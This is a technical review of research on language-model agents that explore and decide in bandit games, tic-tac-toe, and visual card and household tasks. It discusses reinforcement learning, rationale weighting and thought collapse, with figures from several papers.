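The one full reply that Schmied and colleagues print is a poor fit for two possible explanations of the Gemma result. The usual explanation is that the model identifies the right action but doesn't take it. Another is that the rationale has little influence on the action.

In response to the log of 11 presses above, the model gives blue a value of 1.17 and green 1.47, both too low but in the right order. It correctly gives the untested buttons infinite values and adds that it will explore them later. In the next sentence, it contradicts those values by naming green as the button with the highest value, and it ends the reply with the matching action, ACTION=green. The model then explains that green scores higher because more presses have made its average more reliable, which is backwards because UCB gives a larger bonus to buttons with fewer presses.

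The scoring compared only the table and the action, so it doesn't measure how often the reasoning between them went wrong, as it did here. The results stayed similar when the researchers told the model outright that buttons with infinite values are always better. A short program that picked the highest value from the model's own table would have chosen the optimal button at about 90% of steps, compared with 22% for the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends having an external interpreter run the algorithm that the model writes.

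In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on the link between text and action. They studied gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, in a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door. They combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, then made the model name an action immediately. It gave 60% to 67% probability to the action that matched the borrowed reasoning and 13% to 17% to the one that matched the map. In another test, they added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the action when the model had given less than 70% probability to the action it would otherwise have taken, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or more.

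The same model also failed to use facts it could report. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which it correctly answered that a wall blocked its path but walked into the wall anyway. They also asked it six questions about its current state at various points in its reasoning. In 66 of the 161 cases where its preferred action changed from good to bad, all six answers stayed correct. The questions were separate from the reasoning, so the answers show what the model could report, which may differ from what it was using to choose an action.

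An agent's text and actions can therefore be strongly linked even when the agent leaves some of its knowledge unused. Gemma's most likely weak point is the step from the calculated values to a written conclusion, but the evidence for this is one printed reply and experiments with a different model.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, offer a third explanation. They had five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, choose batches of chemistry and biology experiments. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces but mostly picked experiments close to those already in the prompt. The strength of a model's stated intention to explore did not correlate with how rare or novel its choices were. Removing the history from the prompt increased exploration. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models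 sincerely try to explore but are bad at it. This explanation is plausible in a large space of experiments, where finding an informative one takes skill, but it accounts for less in the button game, where the agent only has to name a color missing from the log.

### Whether newer models explore better

Some newer models do well when the game is easy. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on games with three arms and fixed payouts. It scaled regret so that always choosing the best arm scores 0 and always choosing the worst scores 1. When the arms had random strings as names, Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 to 0.16 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as UCB. OLMo-3.1-32B did worse, at 0.29 to 0.47.

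The researchers then gave the arms misleading names. When the names were ranks, such as "Highest" for the arm with the lowest reward, Qwen3's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, and OLMo's reached 1.00 in one version of the game. Misleading adjectives, such as "Phenomenal" for the worst arm, raised Qwen3's regret only to between 0.29 and 0.34. Gemini was mostly unaffected, but its regret reached 0.56 when recommending clothes whose names suggested the wrong choice. With only ten runs per condition, small differences mean little, but the effect of the rank names on Qwen3 and OLMo is large.

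Noise makes the game harder. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model was asked to pass arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds, GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B tended to settle on one agent, often the worse one, within the first few rounds and stay with it. UCB usually ended up favoring the better agent.

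*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used larger search problems. In one, the model explores a tree in which some branches give high rewards early but lead nowhere. With 36 queries, GPT-5 found 58% of the maximum reward, while a simple program that chose branches partly at random found 94%. The paper also tested three smaller models on three tasks, with and without a reasoning mode. At the same budget, reasoning lowered the score in seven of the nine comparisons. Each comparison used a single problem, so the exact count is weak evidence, but reasoning showed no clear benefit.

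Reasoning seems to help more with interpreting evidence than with collecting it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave models and 46 people four buttons, one of which lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The players pressed buttons for up to 15 rounds and then had to name the odd one out. For eight models, extended reasoning cut the losses from drawing wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but cut the losses from poor choices of which button to press by only 3.0. Every model chose buttons less well than the human players did. This weakness differs from greediness, because presses in this game earn no reward and the best strategy is to keep pressing the button most likely to be the odd one.

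*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) likewise found that thinking made models behave more like people in games with two stable arms, but that when there were four arms and the payouts changed over time, models still did much less deliberate exploration than people did.

Simple remedies have mixed results. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, mainly changes surface behavior and leaves the underlying strategy in place. In Austin and colleagues' games, a warning about misleading names combined with an instruction to explore increased coverage. In Choi and colleagues' more complex tasks, agents prompted to balance exploring and exploiting often did worse than agents that chose partners at random. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement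 learning have both improved exploration on tasks like those used in training, according to *When Greedy Wins* (2025).

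## Bandit games and tic-tac-toe after reinforcement learning

Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 on the button game, but not the 27B version. Training ran for 30,000 updates of 128 replies each. That came to about 3.8 million presses, or 77,000 games, so each of the 512 sets of buttons in the training pool came up about 150 times. During training, the model sampled each token from its own probabilities. In tests, which used sets from outside the pool, it always chose the most likely next token, so any exploration was a response to the log rather than a result of random sampling.

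### Regret, coverage and repetition

Training lowered the 2B model's regret with 5, 10 and 20 buttons and at all three noise levels. The model was also tested on recommending movies, a game in which each choice comes with a description of a user. It barely matched random recommendations with prompting alone, but after training it did about as well as a version of UCB made for such games.

Schmied and colleagues report in the main text that training also lowered the 9B model's regret, but they note in the appendix that the prompted 9B model outperformed the trained one in the same comparison. They suggest that the trained model explored more and that 50 presses were too few for the extra exploration to help. They report coverage after training only for the 2B model, so the paper does not test this explanation.

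The 2B model's coverage rose by 12 percentage points with ten buttons, from about 40% to just over half, and by 13 points with 20 buttons. With ten buttons, its coverage was still below the untrained 9B model's 65%. The 2B model's coverage was lower after 10,000 updates than at the start, and began to rise only after that.

Greedy play is probably easier to learn from payouts than exploration. Pressing the leading button brings a reward at once, while the benefit of testing a new one is spread over the rest of the game and mixed with random variation in the payouts. At medium noise, each payout has a standard deviation of 1 around its button's average. The first press gets credit for all 50 payouts, and their combined noise has a standard deviation of about 7. If an early test leads the agent to a button that pays 0.1 more per press, the agent gains at most 5 over the whole game.

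Training also made the 2B model less likely to choose the most common button in the log. When the log contained no more than ten repeats of a button, the share of "frequent" choices fell from 70% to 35%. The share of "other" choices, neither the most common button nor the best one so far, rose from 8% to 35%. These may include both sensible tests of new buttons and presses of buttons that had already given poor rewards, which the categories don't separate.

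The model's habit of making the frequent choice remained strong when a log contained many repetitions. This may be partly because training games lasted only 50 presses, so the model had never seen a log with 100 repetitions. Over all logs, it made the frequent choice 67% of the time, compared with 96% before training.

### The knowing-doing gap after training

Schmied and colleagues claim in their abstract that reinforcement learning narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but they measured that gap only in the 27B model, which they did not train.

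The evidence for the claim is lower regret and wider coverage. This is relevant because the gap in the 27B model consisted mostly of failures to press untested buttons. But a model can learn to press more buttons without calculating anything, and its regret would fall in the same way. These experiments therefore don't show whether trained models act more often on what they have worked out.

### Helping the agent explore

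Because coverage stayed low, Schmied and colleagues tried seven ways to increase exploration on the ten-button game. Three changed what the model read or wrote, by shuffling the color names in the log, adding a summary of each button's average, or asking the model to correct its first answer. Another, self-consistency, had the model write 16 replies and took a majority vote on the action. Voting favors the action the model already chooses most often, so it seems unlikely to produce rare ones.

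A fifth aid replaced one press in ten with a press of a random button. That gives about five random presses per game, some of which land on buttons the agent has already tested. The researchers tried several rates and found it hard to get both good coverage and low regret.

The best results came from making the agent press every button once at the start, which had already helped the untrained models. Those ten presses supplied evidence that the trained 2B model still collected only in part after 30,000 updates. As before training, the agent was weaker at collecting evidence than at using it. A designer whose agent has ten quick, harmless actions can write this step into the program and skip the training. The step wouldn't work for a shopping agent, which faces far too many pages to open each one and can't test a purchase by making it.

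The researchers gave the forced presses a prewritten rationale, that the button had not been tried yet, so that the model could train on them. According to the appendix, they used the same sentence for the random presses. A randomly chosen button may well have been pressed before, which would make the sentence false, but a good payout would still have reinforced it.

The last aid was a 1-point bonus during training for the first press of each button in a game. It raised the trained 2B model's coverage from 50% to 70% and brought its regret closer to UCB's. The bonus helped because it rewarded exploration on the press itself, so the training signal for exploring no longer depended only on the 49 later rewards. The buttons' averages come from a normal distribution centered on 0, so an untested button has an expected reward of 0. An agent that leaves a button averaging 0.8 to test a new one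 expects to lose 0.8 on that press without the bonus and to gain 0.2 with it.

The bonus also changes the goal slightly, because the agent still gets 1 point for testing a new button on the last press, when the information is useless. A designer who wants low regret has to consider the length of the game when choosing the size of the bonus.

### Rationales and their length

To test whether the written reasoning mattered, Schmied and colleagues trained a 2B model that had to name its button immediately, within 16 tokens. After reinforcement learning, it barely matched the model that wrote rationales but had not undergone reinforcement learning.

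A 2B model can evidently play the game well without writing out its reasoning first. In the same experiments, supervised fine-tuning on UCB demonstrations brought the model close to UCB's regret, whether the demonstrations included the written arithmetic or only the actions. Reinforcement learning, however, can only strengthen play that the model already produces occasionally, and without rationales the untrained model pressed just a quarter of the buttons. The rationales may have helped mainly by leading the model to try more actions during training.

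Longer replies also helped. With limits of 16 or 64 tokens, models instructed to reason learned to fit a rationale and an action within the limit to avoid the penalty for invalid replies, but these short rationales did not improve their play. With a limit of 512 tokens, twice the usual, the 2B model's replies grew longer over training and its regret fell to the level of the trained 9B model. This result is less impressive if training made the 9B model worse.

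The extra length slows training. At 500 tokens a step, a batch of 16 games takes 400,000 tokens, and generating them can take up most of the training time.

### When there is an expert to copy

Imitating UCB brought the 2B model closer to UCB's regret than learning from payouts did. Where a near-ideal player exists, costs little to run and can demonstrate the situations that the agent will meet, reinforcement learning has little to add to performance. (In the button game one could go further and let UCB press the buttons, since it is a few lines of code.)

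The third condition tends to be the one that fails. *When Greedy Wins* trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed games of 50 presses, then tested them on games of 300. The prompt gave each arm's average payout and number of presses instead of a full log. A 7B model that imitated written UCB calculations held up well overall, but its arithmetic errors jumped at press 51, the first beyond the length of its training games. Another copy, trained on games where every payout was 0 or 1, made systematic mistakes in simple sums when it played games with negative payouts, and then often disregarded its own results.

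The same study tried a compromise between imitation and reinforcement learning. The model could write any reasoning, and it received a reward of 1 if its action matched UCB's choice and 0 otherwise. This removes the difficulty of credit assignment, because each press is rewarded separately. In the first 50 presses, the average payout was 0.55 before training, 0.81 after training on payouts, and 0.92 after training on either the matching reward or the written demonstrations. UCB averaged 0.91. The matching reward also produced an agent that coped with negative payouts.

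A further version of the reward needs no expert but does require the trainer to know the arms' true averages:

$$\tilde r_t=\frac{\mu_{a_t}-\mu_{\min}}{\mu^*-\mu_{\min}}$$

This reward is always 1 for choosing the best arm and 0 for choosing the worst, regardless of the actual payout. Removing the randomness from the reward helped the 7B model when payouts were noisy. The 3B model did not improve with this reward, although it did learn from UCB, both by copying it and through the matching reward. Gemma's 2B model had improved on raw payouts, so size alone can't explain the 3B model's failure. The models and prompts also differed, and nobody has isolated which difference mattered.

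*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) concluded that imitating expert play was not enough to reach professional-level poker, partly because the dataset was limited. It then used a solver, a program that computes near-optimal poker strategies, to score each of the model's actions, and used those scores as the reward for PPO. This meant the model could get feedback on hands that no demonstration covered.

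Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) used no expert in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*. Their model plays the same game several times, a program keeps the attempts with the lowest regret, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model on those attempts, including the reasoning it wrote. The cycle then repeats. They tested this on three open models of moderate size and on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and report lower regret and improvements that carried over to games with other lengths, numbers of actions, kinds of reward and settings.

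Selecting games this way is risky because low regret can come from luck. A model that happens to press the best button first and keeps pressing it has no regret, so its reasoning for ignoring the other nine would go into the training data. Park and colleagues found that this problem did not dominate in a small Transformer they trained on numbers instead of words. It explored early and settled later, and by the end of a game it had abandoned the best arm less often than a greedy rule had. Its regret grew more slowly than before training, though still faster than UCB's.

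### Tic-tac-toe

Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2B model on tic-tac-toe for 12,000 updates against three opponents: a random player, a tree search program that picks moves by simulating many games, and a version of that program that moves at random half the time. The model's results improved against all three.

Against the random player, the average return rose from 0.15 to 0.75. A loss counts as −1, so a return of 0.15 means that wins exceeded losses by 15 percentage points, although the paper equates it with winning 15% of games. If both players choose empty squares at random, the one who moves first averages about 0.30. The agent moves first in the paper's example, and if it always did, the untrained model played worse than chance.

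The agent's average score against the full tree search rose from −0.95 to 0. Neither side can force a win in tic-tac-toe, so 0 is the best possible result against a perfect opponent, but it may overstate the agent's skill. An agent that always writes its most likely reply needs only a few safe lines of play if its opponent tends to answer in the same way. A perfect player moving first would also beat a random opponent in nearly every game, while the trained agent averaged 0.75. The agent faced the same kinds of opponent in training and testing, so the results don't show how it would do against an unfamiliar one.

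These figures depend on a list of legal moves in the prompt. Without the list, the return against the random player after training was 0.45. This seems to be a case of misreading the board, since the board in the prompt already marks every empty square with a 0. Schmied and colleagues instead treat it as another failure to explore, like the untested buttons. Adding the list, which takes one line of ordinary code, raised the return by 0.30, half as much as the whole improvement from training.

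### Trained agents that give up too soon

*When Greedy Wins* confirms that reinforcement learning lowers regret in bandit games, and that the improvement lasts in games six times as long as those in training. Agents trained on one family of payouts also did fairly well on another, though those trained on task rewards varied more in their worst games. But the study casts doubt on whether such agents have learned to explore. The table shows how 7B models and three simple rules performed in 64 games of 300 presses each.

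| Player | Presses of the best arm, whole game | Presses of the arm then ahead, first 50 | Games with no press of the best arm after press 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 48.7% | 0 |
| Trained on payouts | 79.8% | 78.3% | 1 |
| Trained on UCB demonstrations | 81.3% | 83.5% | 4 |
| Trained to match UCB's choice | 85.7% | 85.4% | 5 |
| UCB | 80.6% | 83.3% | 2 |
| Greedy rule | 71.7% | 90.0% | 16 |
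| Thompson sampling | 78.5% | 67.0% | 0 |

Thompson sampling, another standard method, picks each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. The model with the best average permanently abandoned the best arm in 5 of 64 games, which the untrained model never did. These counts are too small to make much of the difference between 1 and 4. The change in the middle column is much larger, with all three trained models choosing the leading arm far more often than the untrained model did.

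Gemma's coverage went up, in contrast to this result, but the two models had very different starting points. Gemma 2B settled after a few presses and tested too little. Qwen's 7B model chose the leading arm less than half the time, compared with 83% for UCB, so it was wasting presses on arms it had good reason to drop. A reward for total payout over 50 presses favors whatever level of exploration maximizes that total. It would push Gemma to explore more and Qwen to explore less, and it gives neither model a reason to guard against the rare game in which giving up early turns out very badly.

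The reasoning of the model that learned to match UCB shows how this can happen. Early in training it wrote the correct UCB formula and made mistakes in the arithmetic. By the end, 98% of its rationales used a different formula:

$$\bar r_t(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(N_t(a)+1\big)}{N_t(a)}}$$

The correct version has $\ln t$ in place of $\ln(N_t(a)+1)$, so an arm's bonus keeps growing while other arms are pressed, whereas in the model's version it stays fixed until that arm is pressed again. Suppose $C=0.5$, the teacher's setting, and one arm paid −0.3 on its only press while another averages 0.6 and gets all the other presses. Under the correct formula, the first arm's score passes the second's shortly before press 70, and the first arm is pressed again. Under the model's formula, its score stays at about 0.12, too low for the arm to be chosen again.

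The reward depended only on whether the model's action matched UCB's. Late in a game, UCB nearly always chooses the leading arm, so a formula that favors that arm earns almost the same reward as the correct one. As a result, training replaced a correct statement of the method with an incorrect one. The new formula described the model's choices better than true UCB did, but only loosely. The model still made frequent arithmetic errors, and when it departed from its own formula, it chose the leading arm more than 86% of the time.

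### Training across several attempts

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* proposes that an agent can learn to explore from ordinary reward alone under three conditions: the tasks have recurring structure, the agent has a memory, and rewards can be credited to actions taken much earlier. The button game meets all three in principle, since the buttons stay the same for 50 presses, the log serves as memory, and each press gets credit for all later payouts. Gemma's modest gains suggest that the third condition is hard to meet in practice when the later payouts are noisy.

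Many agent tasks fail the third condition outright. An agent that opens the wrong cupboards and runs out of steps gets a reward of 0, even if it has learned where the pan is not. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, addressed this by training across up to three successive attempts at the same task. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The reflection and the record of the attempt then go into the context for the next one. With $g^{(m)}$ as the return of attempt $m$ and $g^{(n)}_t$ as the return from step $t$ of attempt $n$ onward, the credit for that step is

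$$G^{(n)}_t=g^{(n)}_t+\sum_{m>n}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g^{(m)}$$

The usual value of $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 0.6. If the agent fails once and then succeeds with a return of 1, every step of the failed attempt gets a credit of 0.6, whereas ordinary training would give those steps none. Immediate success still gets more, with a credit of 1.

They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-4B and the same number of attempts per update for both. The table shows success rates within one and three attempts, alongside those of the strongest of four ordinary algorithms. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

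| Task | Ordinary training, 1 attempt | Ordinary training, 3 attempts | Across attempts, 1 attempt | Across attempts, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

After ordinary training, the agent gained little from a second attempt. Jiang and colleagues also found that this training reduced the variety of the agent's trajectories, so an agent that failed once was likely to fail again in much the same way. Training across attempts preserved more variety, but the added exploration lowered first-attempt success somewhat in Minesweeper and WebShop. A user who allows only one attempt would be better off with the ordinarily trained agent on those two tasks.

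The gains from training across attempts carried over to harder and unfamiliar tasks. With the largest number of boxes or mines, its lead over ordinary training was about 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in Minesweeper. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, the researchers held back two kinds of chore from training. Success at cooling an object and putting it away was 58% after ordinary training and 81% after training across attempts. Success at chores with two objects was 36% and 50%, respectively.

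In Sokoban and Minesweeper, agents did better with only their written reflections than with only a record of their moves. With reflections alone, they succeeded in 56% of Sokoban puzzles and 81% of Minesweeper games, compared with 35% and 70% with the record alone. Training rewards a reflection based on the next attempt, so it can favor reflections that help. In the button game, by contrast, the program discarded each rationale after a single press. The method took about twice as long to train because the attempts have to run one after another.

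Much stronger models can also settle on a strategy too early when the actions are large and computationally demanding. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, studied 1,338 trajectories in which frontier agents trained another language model from start to finish. The agents carried out the training reliably, but they changed strategy in only 2.1% of transitions between training runs, and their default strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Staying with a strategy was a mistake in at least some cases, although it can be reasonable when each test takes hours of computing. A single instruction partway through the work improved the result by up to 17 points over what the agent achieved alone on the same budget.

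## Card games and household scenes in pictures: weighting and correcting the reasoning

The agent receives the button game and tic-tac-toe as text. A vision-language model also accepts pictures, and its rationale has to describe what it sees before it can reason about it in writing. In *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on multi-step tasks with PPO. Their model, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, is old by now, but later papers still use their tasks and compare results with their method, usually called RL4VLM.

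Four of the tasks are card or number games. On the number line, the agent sees a current number and a target between 0 and 5 and moves one step at a time. In the two-card game, it builds a formula equal to 12, adding one number or operator per step. The 24-point game works the same way with four cards and a target of 24, and an attempt can last 20 steps. The fourth game is blackjack. The researchers also used ALFWorld, the household simulation, this time with a picture of each scene.

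In the formula games, the prompt asks the model to list the cards, copy the current formula, write its thoughts and then name an action. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 20,000 to 50,000 example replies in this format for each task. The examples came from solver programs for the card games and from OpenAI's GPT-4V for ALFWorld.

### How much weight the rationale gets

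PPO compares the new and old probabilities of what the model wrote. Zhai and colleagues measured how much each part of the reply contributes to the logarithm of that probability. In the 24-point game, the average was −37.6 for the rationale and 0.0 for the action. In ALFWorld the figures were −20.3 and −0.4. They were concerned that the wording of the rationale would swamp the action, which is the only part the game responds to, so they scaled the rationale's share down by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

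$$\log\tilde\pi_\theta(a\mid o)=\lambda\,\log\pi_\theta(z\mid o)+\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,z)$$

Here $o$ is the picture and prompt, $z$ the rationale and $a$ the action. With $\lambda=0.3$, the total for the 24-point game is 0.3 × (−37.6) + 0.0, or about −11.3. The rationale still accounts for all of it, as it would at any $\lambda$ above 0, so the size of the total can't be the whole reason why the weight matters. Its effect is easier to see in PPO's ratio, which becomes

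$$\rho=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z\mid o)}\right)^{\lambda}\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid o,z)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid o,z)}$$

If an update makes a rationale 1.5 times as likely and leaves the action's probability unchanged, the ratio without the weight is 1.5, which is past a clipping limit of 1.2. With $\lambda=0.3$ the ratio is about 1.13, and it reaches 1.2 only when the rationale is 1.84 times as likely. The weight therefore weakens each update to the rationale but lets the updates continue for longer before clipping stops them.

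On the number line, training worked with $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 0.5 but failed at 0.1 or less and at 0.7 or more. The failure at the low end makes sense given the measured probabilities. A log-probability of 0.0 means that the action is almost certain once the rationale is written, so its gradient is close to zero. Rewards can then change the agent's behavior only by changing the rationale, which a very small $\lambda$ prevents.

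The failure at high $\lambda$ is harder to explain, because the policy gradient weights the rationale and the action equally, which corresponds to $\lambda=1$. Zhai and colleagues attribute the failure to the rationale influencing the estimated action probability too much. Using a single ratio for the whole reply may contribute, because many small token changes can together trigger the clipping.

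Bredis, Dereka and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds*. They dropped $\lambda$, gave each token its own ratio, and had the critic estimate value once per step. Reasoning and action tokens had equal weight again, and training was stable. The table shows the best success rates over four runs on a task of walking to an object in a room.

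| Model | $\lambda=0.35$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | No $\lambda$, ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98% ± 0 | 93% ± 7 | 98% ± 2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55% ± 38 | 82% ± 14 | 93% ± 5 |

The best $\lambda$ differed between the two models, so a designer who keeps $\lambda$ has to retune it for each new model. With the right value, the older method, RL4VLM, did equally well on Qwen. In a comparison across six environments, Bredis and colleagues plot RL4VLM as an average over several values of $\lambda$, which makes it look worse than a tuned run would.

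A single weight also treats every word of a rationale alike. In *Towards Efficient Online Tuning of VLM Agents via Counterfactual Soft Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2025) estimated a separate weight for each token. They trained a second model to predict the action from the full reply, then blanked out one token at a time and measured how much the predicted probability of the action changed. Fewer than 10% of tokens had a large effect, and over 80% had little effect. Their method encourages variety mainly in the influential tokens, and improved on existing training methods by an average of 9.3% in card games and 16.7% in household tasks.

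The test keeps the rest of the reply fixed, including the words that name the action, so it doesn't show that 80% of the reasoning has no effect. A sentence that led the model to write "stand" instead of "hit" would get a low weight if the second model could still read the word "stand".

### Training with and without rationales

To test whether the reasoning helped, Zhai and colleagues trained a second version of the model that wrote only an action. They first fine-tuned it on the same examples with the reasoning removed. The table also includes a small network that took its input from the same kind of image encoder and chose actions without generating text.

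| Task | Before RL | After RL, with rationales | After RL, actions only | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number line | 24.8% | 89.4% | 26.9% | 87.1% |
| Two cards, target 12 | 23.0% | 50.0% | 29.9% | 0% |
| Four cards, target 24 | 2.6% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Blackjack | 23.1% | 40.2% | 40.4% | 38.8% |
| Average of the card tasks | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.3% | 31.5% |
| ALFWorld | 17.7% | 21.7% | 16.3% | 0% |

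The results after training are the best points on the training curves, which flatters all the methods somewhat.

Rationales made a large difference on the number line, but the game does not require them, since the small network reached 87.1% without them. They seem to have made the language model easier to train, perhaps by leading it to try more actions, as with Gemma 2B in the button game. Rationales made no difference in blackjack, which has only two actions and depends heavily on luck.

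The ALFWorld gain is small and uneven. Success at cooling an object and putting it away rose from 0 to 18.8%, while success at chores with two objects fell from 28.6% to 18.0%.

Training did not help in the 24-point game. The success rate of 2.3% is very low, even allowing for deals that have no solution. In one failure that Zhai and colleagues print, the cards are a 2, an 8, a 5 and a jack, which counts as 10. The model misreads them as 10, 10, 5 and 9. It correctly works out that 10 + 10 − 5 + 9 = 24, but then adds a second 10 to the formula, which is illegal because there is only one.

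### Thought collapse

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *GTR* that as RL4VLM training went on in this game, the model's rationales lost their variety and stopped matching the cards, which they call thought collapse. At two different points in training, the model wrote "I should append '10' to the current formula" and played 10, although the formula and the cards were different each time.

In one full attempt printed in the paper, the formula gets stuck at "(10-" after three steps. The cards never change during an attempt, but the model keeps listing different ones. It proposes a formula for each imagined hand and plays seven illegal numbers in a row. In an ALFWorld attempt where the task is to put a keychain in a safe, the model repeatedly writes that the picture contains nothing useful and chooses "look" again.

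A larger model and longer training did not solve the problem. The researchers trained LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for 30,000 steps, twice the original number, and both showed the same decline.

In Wei and colleagues' tests, the 7B LLaVA model won only 3.0% of 24-point games before reinforcement learning, which left little room for a decline, and 2.5% after. A later experiment by the same group, in *GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is more convincing because its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, won 22.0% of games after supervised fine-tuning. PPO on the game's rewards alone brought this down to 3.5%. The average return, which training was supposed to maximize, also fell from −3.2 to −13.3, so the model had not found a way to collect reward without winning.

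Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward, which depends only on the action and leaves the rationale unsupervised. Such a reward can't be enough to cause collapse on its own, because the same kind worked on the number line and in the two-card game, where they report that collapse rarely occurs. The 24-point game also requires a long run of correct steps, which an untrained agent hardly ever completes.

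The agent loses 1 point for an illegal action or a wrong formula and earns 10 for a correct formula. LLaVA's average return of −15.3 before training implies a long series of illegal moves in most games, so nearly all its feedback was penalties. Penalties lower the probability of what the model wrote without indicating what would have been better. An agent that ended every game immediately by playing "=" would score −1. The small network's return of −1.12, with no wins, looks very much like the result of this strategy.

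### Correcting each thought

Wei and colleagues proposed Guided Thought Reinforcement (GTR), which adds a second source of feedback. After the agent writes a rationale and an action at each step, a larger model, GPT-4o, receives the picture, the formula and the rationale. It answers questions about whether the agent read the cards correctly, whether its planned formula equals 24 and whether its next move fits the plan. GPT-4o can also call a program that lists every formula that works for the cards it recognizes. If it finds a mistake, it writes a corrected rationale.

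For example, with a 2, an 8, a 5 and a jack, the program would find (10 − 2) × (8 − 5). A corrected rationale at the start of the game could contain the right cards, this formula and the conclusion that the next symbol is an opening bracket.

The game still carries out the agent's own action, and PPO learns from the resulting reward. At the same time, supervised fine-tuning trains the agent to write the corrected rationale $\hat z$, and the two losses are added together:

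$$L=L_{\text{PPO}}-\sum_l\log\pi_\theta(\hat z_l\mid o,\hat z_{<l})$$

The paper describes this as training the action with PPO and the thought by imitation. But its formula for the action's probability still includes the thought, with a weight of 0.5, so the reward also affects the thought.

PPO discards its games after each round of updates because they come from an older version of the policy, but GTR keeps all the corrections and continues to train on them. This follows an imitation method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in which the learner acts for itself and an expert labels the situations it gets into. The examples therefore show the learner what to do after its own mistakes, which it would never see if it only copied perfect games. Keeping the old examples stops it from forgetting what it learned earlier.

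GTR also rewards the agent for a valid format, penalizes repetition in its text, and ends a game early once the cards or the formula rule out a solution. In the failure described above, the formula already began with "10+", and no formula that starts this way reaches 24 with those four cards, so continuing the game could only have produced more penalties. Ending games early does not prevent collapse by itself, since plain PPO also had this help in the later experiment with Qwen and still collapsed.

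The table shows the results at 24 points for LLaVA-7B and its corrector.

| Player | Success | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | −15.30 |
| RL4VLM | 2.5% | −12.95 |
| Imitating corrected thoughts, no PPO | 11.0% | −2.88 |
| GTR | 17.5% | −2.17 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | −6.35 |
| GPT-4o with the solver program | 13.5% | −3.59 |

If Wei and colleagues tested each player on 200 games, as Zhai and colleagues did, GTR won 35, its corrector 27 and the imitator 22. GTR's lead over RL4VLM is far too large to be due to chance, but its lead over the corrector could be. GTR's average return is still lower than that of the small network that never won a game.

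### Which parts of the correction matter

The researchers tried gradually reducing the imitation loss to zero, hoping the agent would first learn to reason and then explore freely. Success did not rise as it had with full guidance, and signs of thought collapse returned. The game's reward was apparently not enough to maintain good rationales, even after the agent had learned to write them.

A weaker corrector also removed the benefit. Without the solver program, GPT-4o's corrections were poor and the agent did not improve. In the GTR-Turbo paper, the agent's success rate in the 24 points game was 6.5% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the corrector and 0% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which failed to produce valid guidance.

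Training the agent to imitate corrected actions as well as corrected thoughts gave worse results. GPT-4o sometimes approved replies whose thought and action did not match, and imitation then reinforced the mismatch. When the agent imitates only the thoughts, the game's reward can still correct the action.

The researchers also tried having a large model score each rationale instead of rewriting it. Returns rose somewhat, but the success rate did not. An agent can learn from a low score that its reasoning is bad, but not the right cards or a working formula, which a corrected rationale contains.

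### Is it distillation?

That last result raises the objection that GTR may do little more than transfer knowledge from GPT-4o and the solver into LLaVA. Training a small model on text from a larger one is called distillation. Most of the ablations fit this view. Imitation without any reward accounts for more than half of the improvement, and the benefit disappears when the corrector is weak.

Thought collapse is not a problem in the two-card game, yet GTR raised the success rate there to 94.5%, compared with 48.0% for RL4VLM. Preventing collapse can't explain much of that gain, so the corrections must have taught the agent something.

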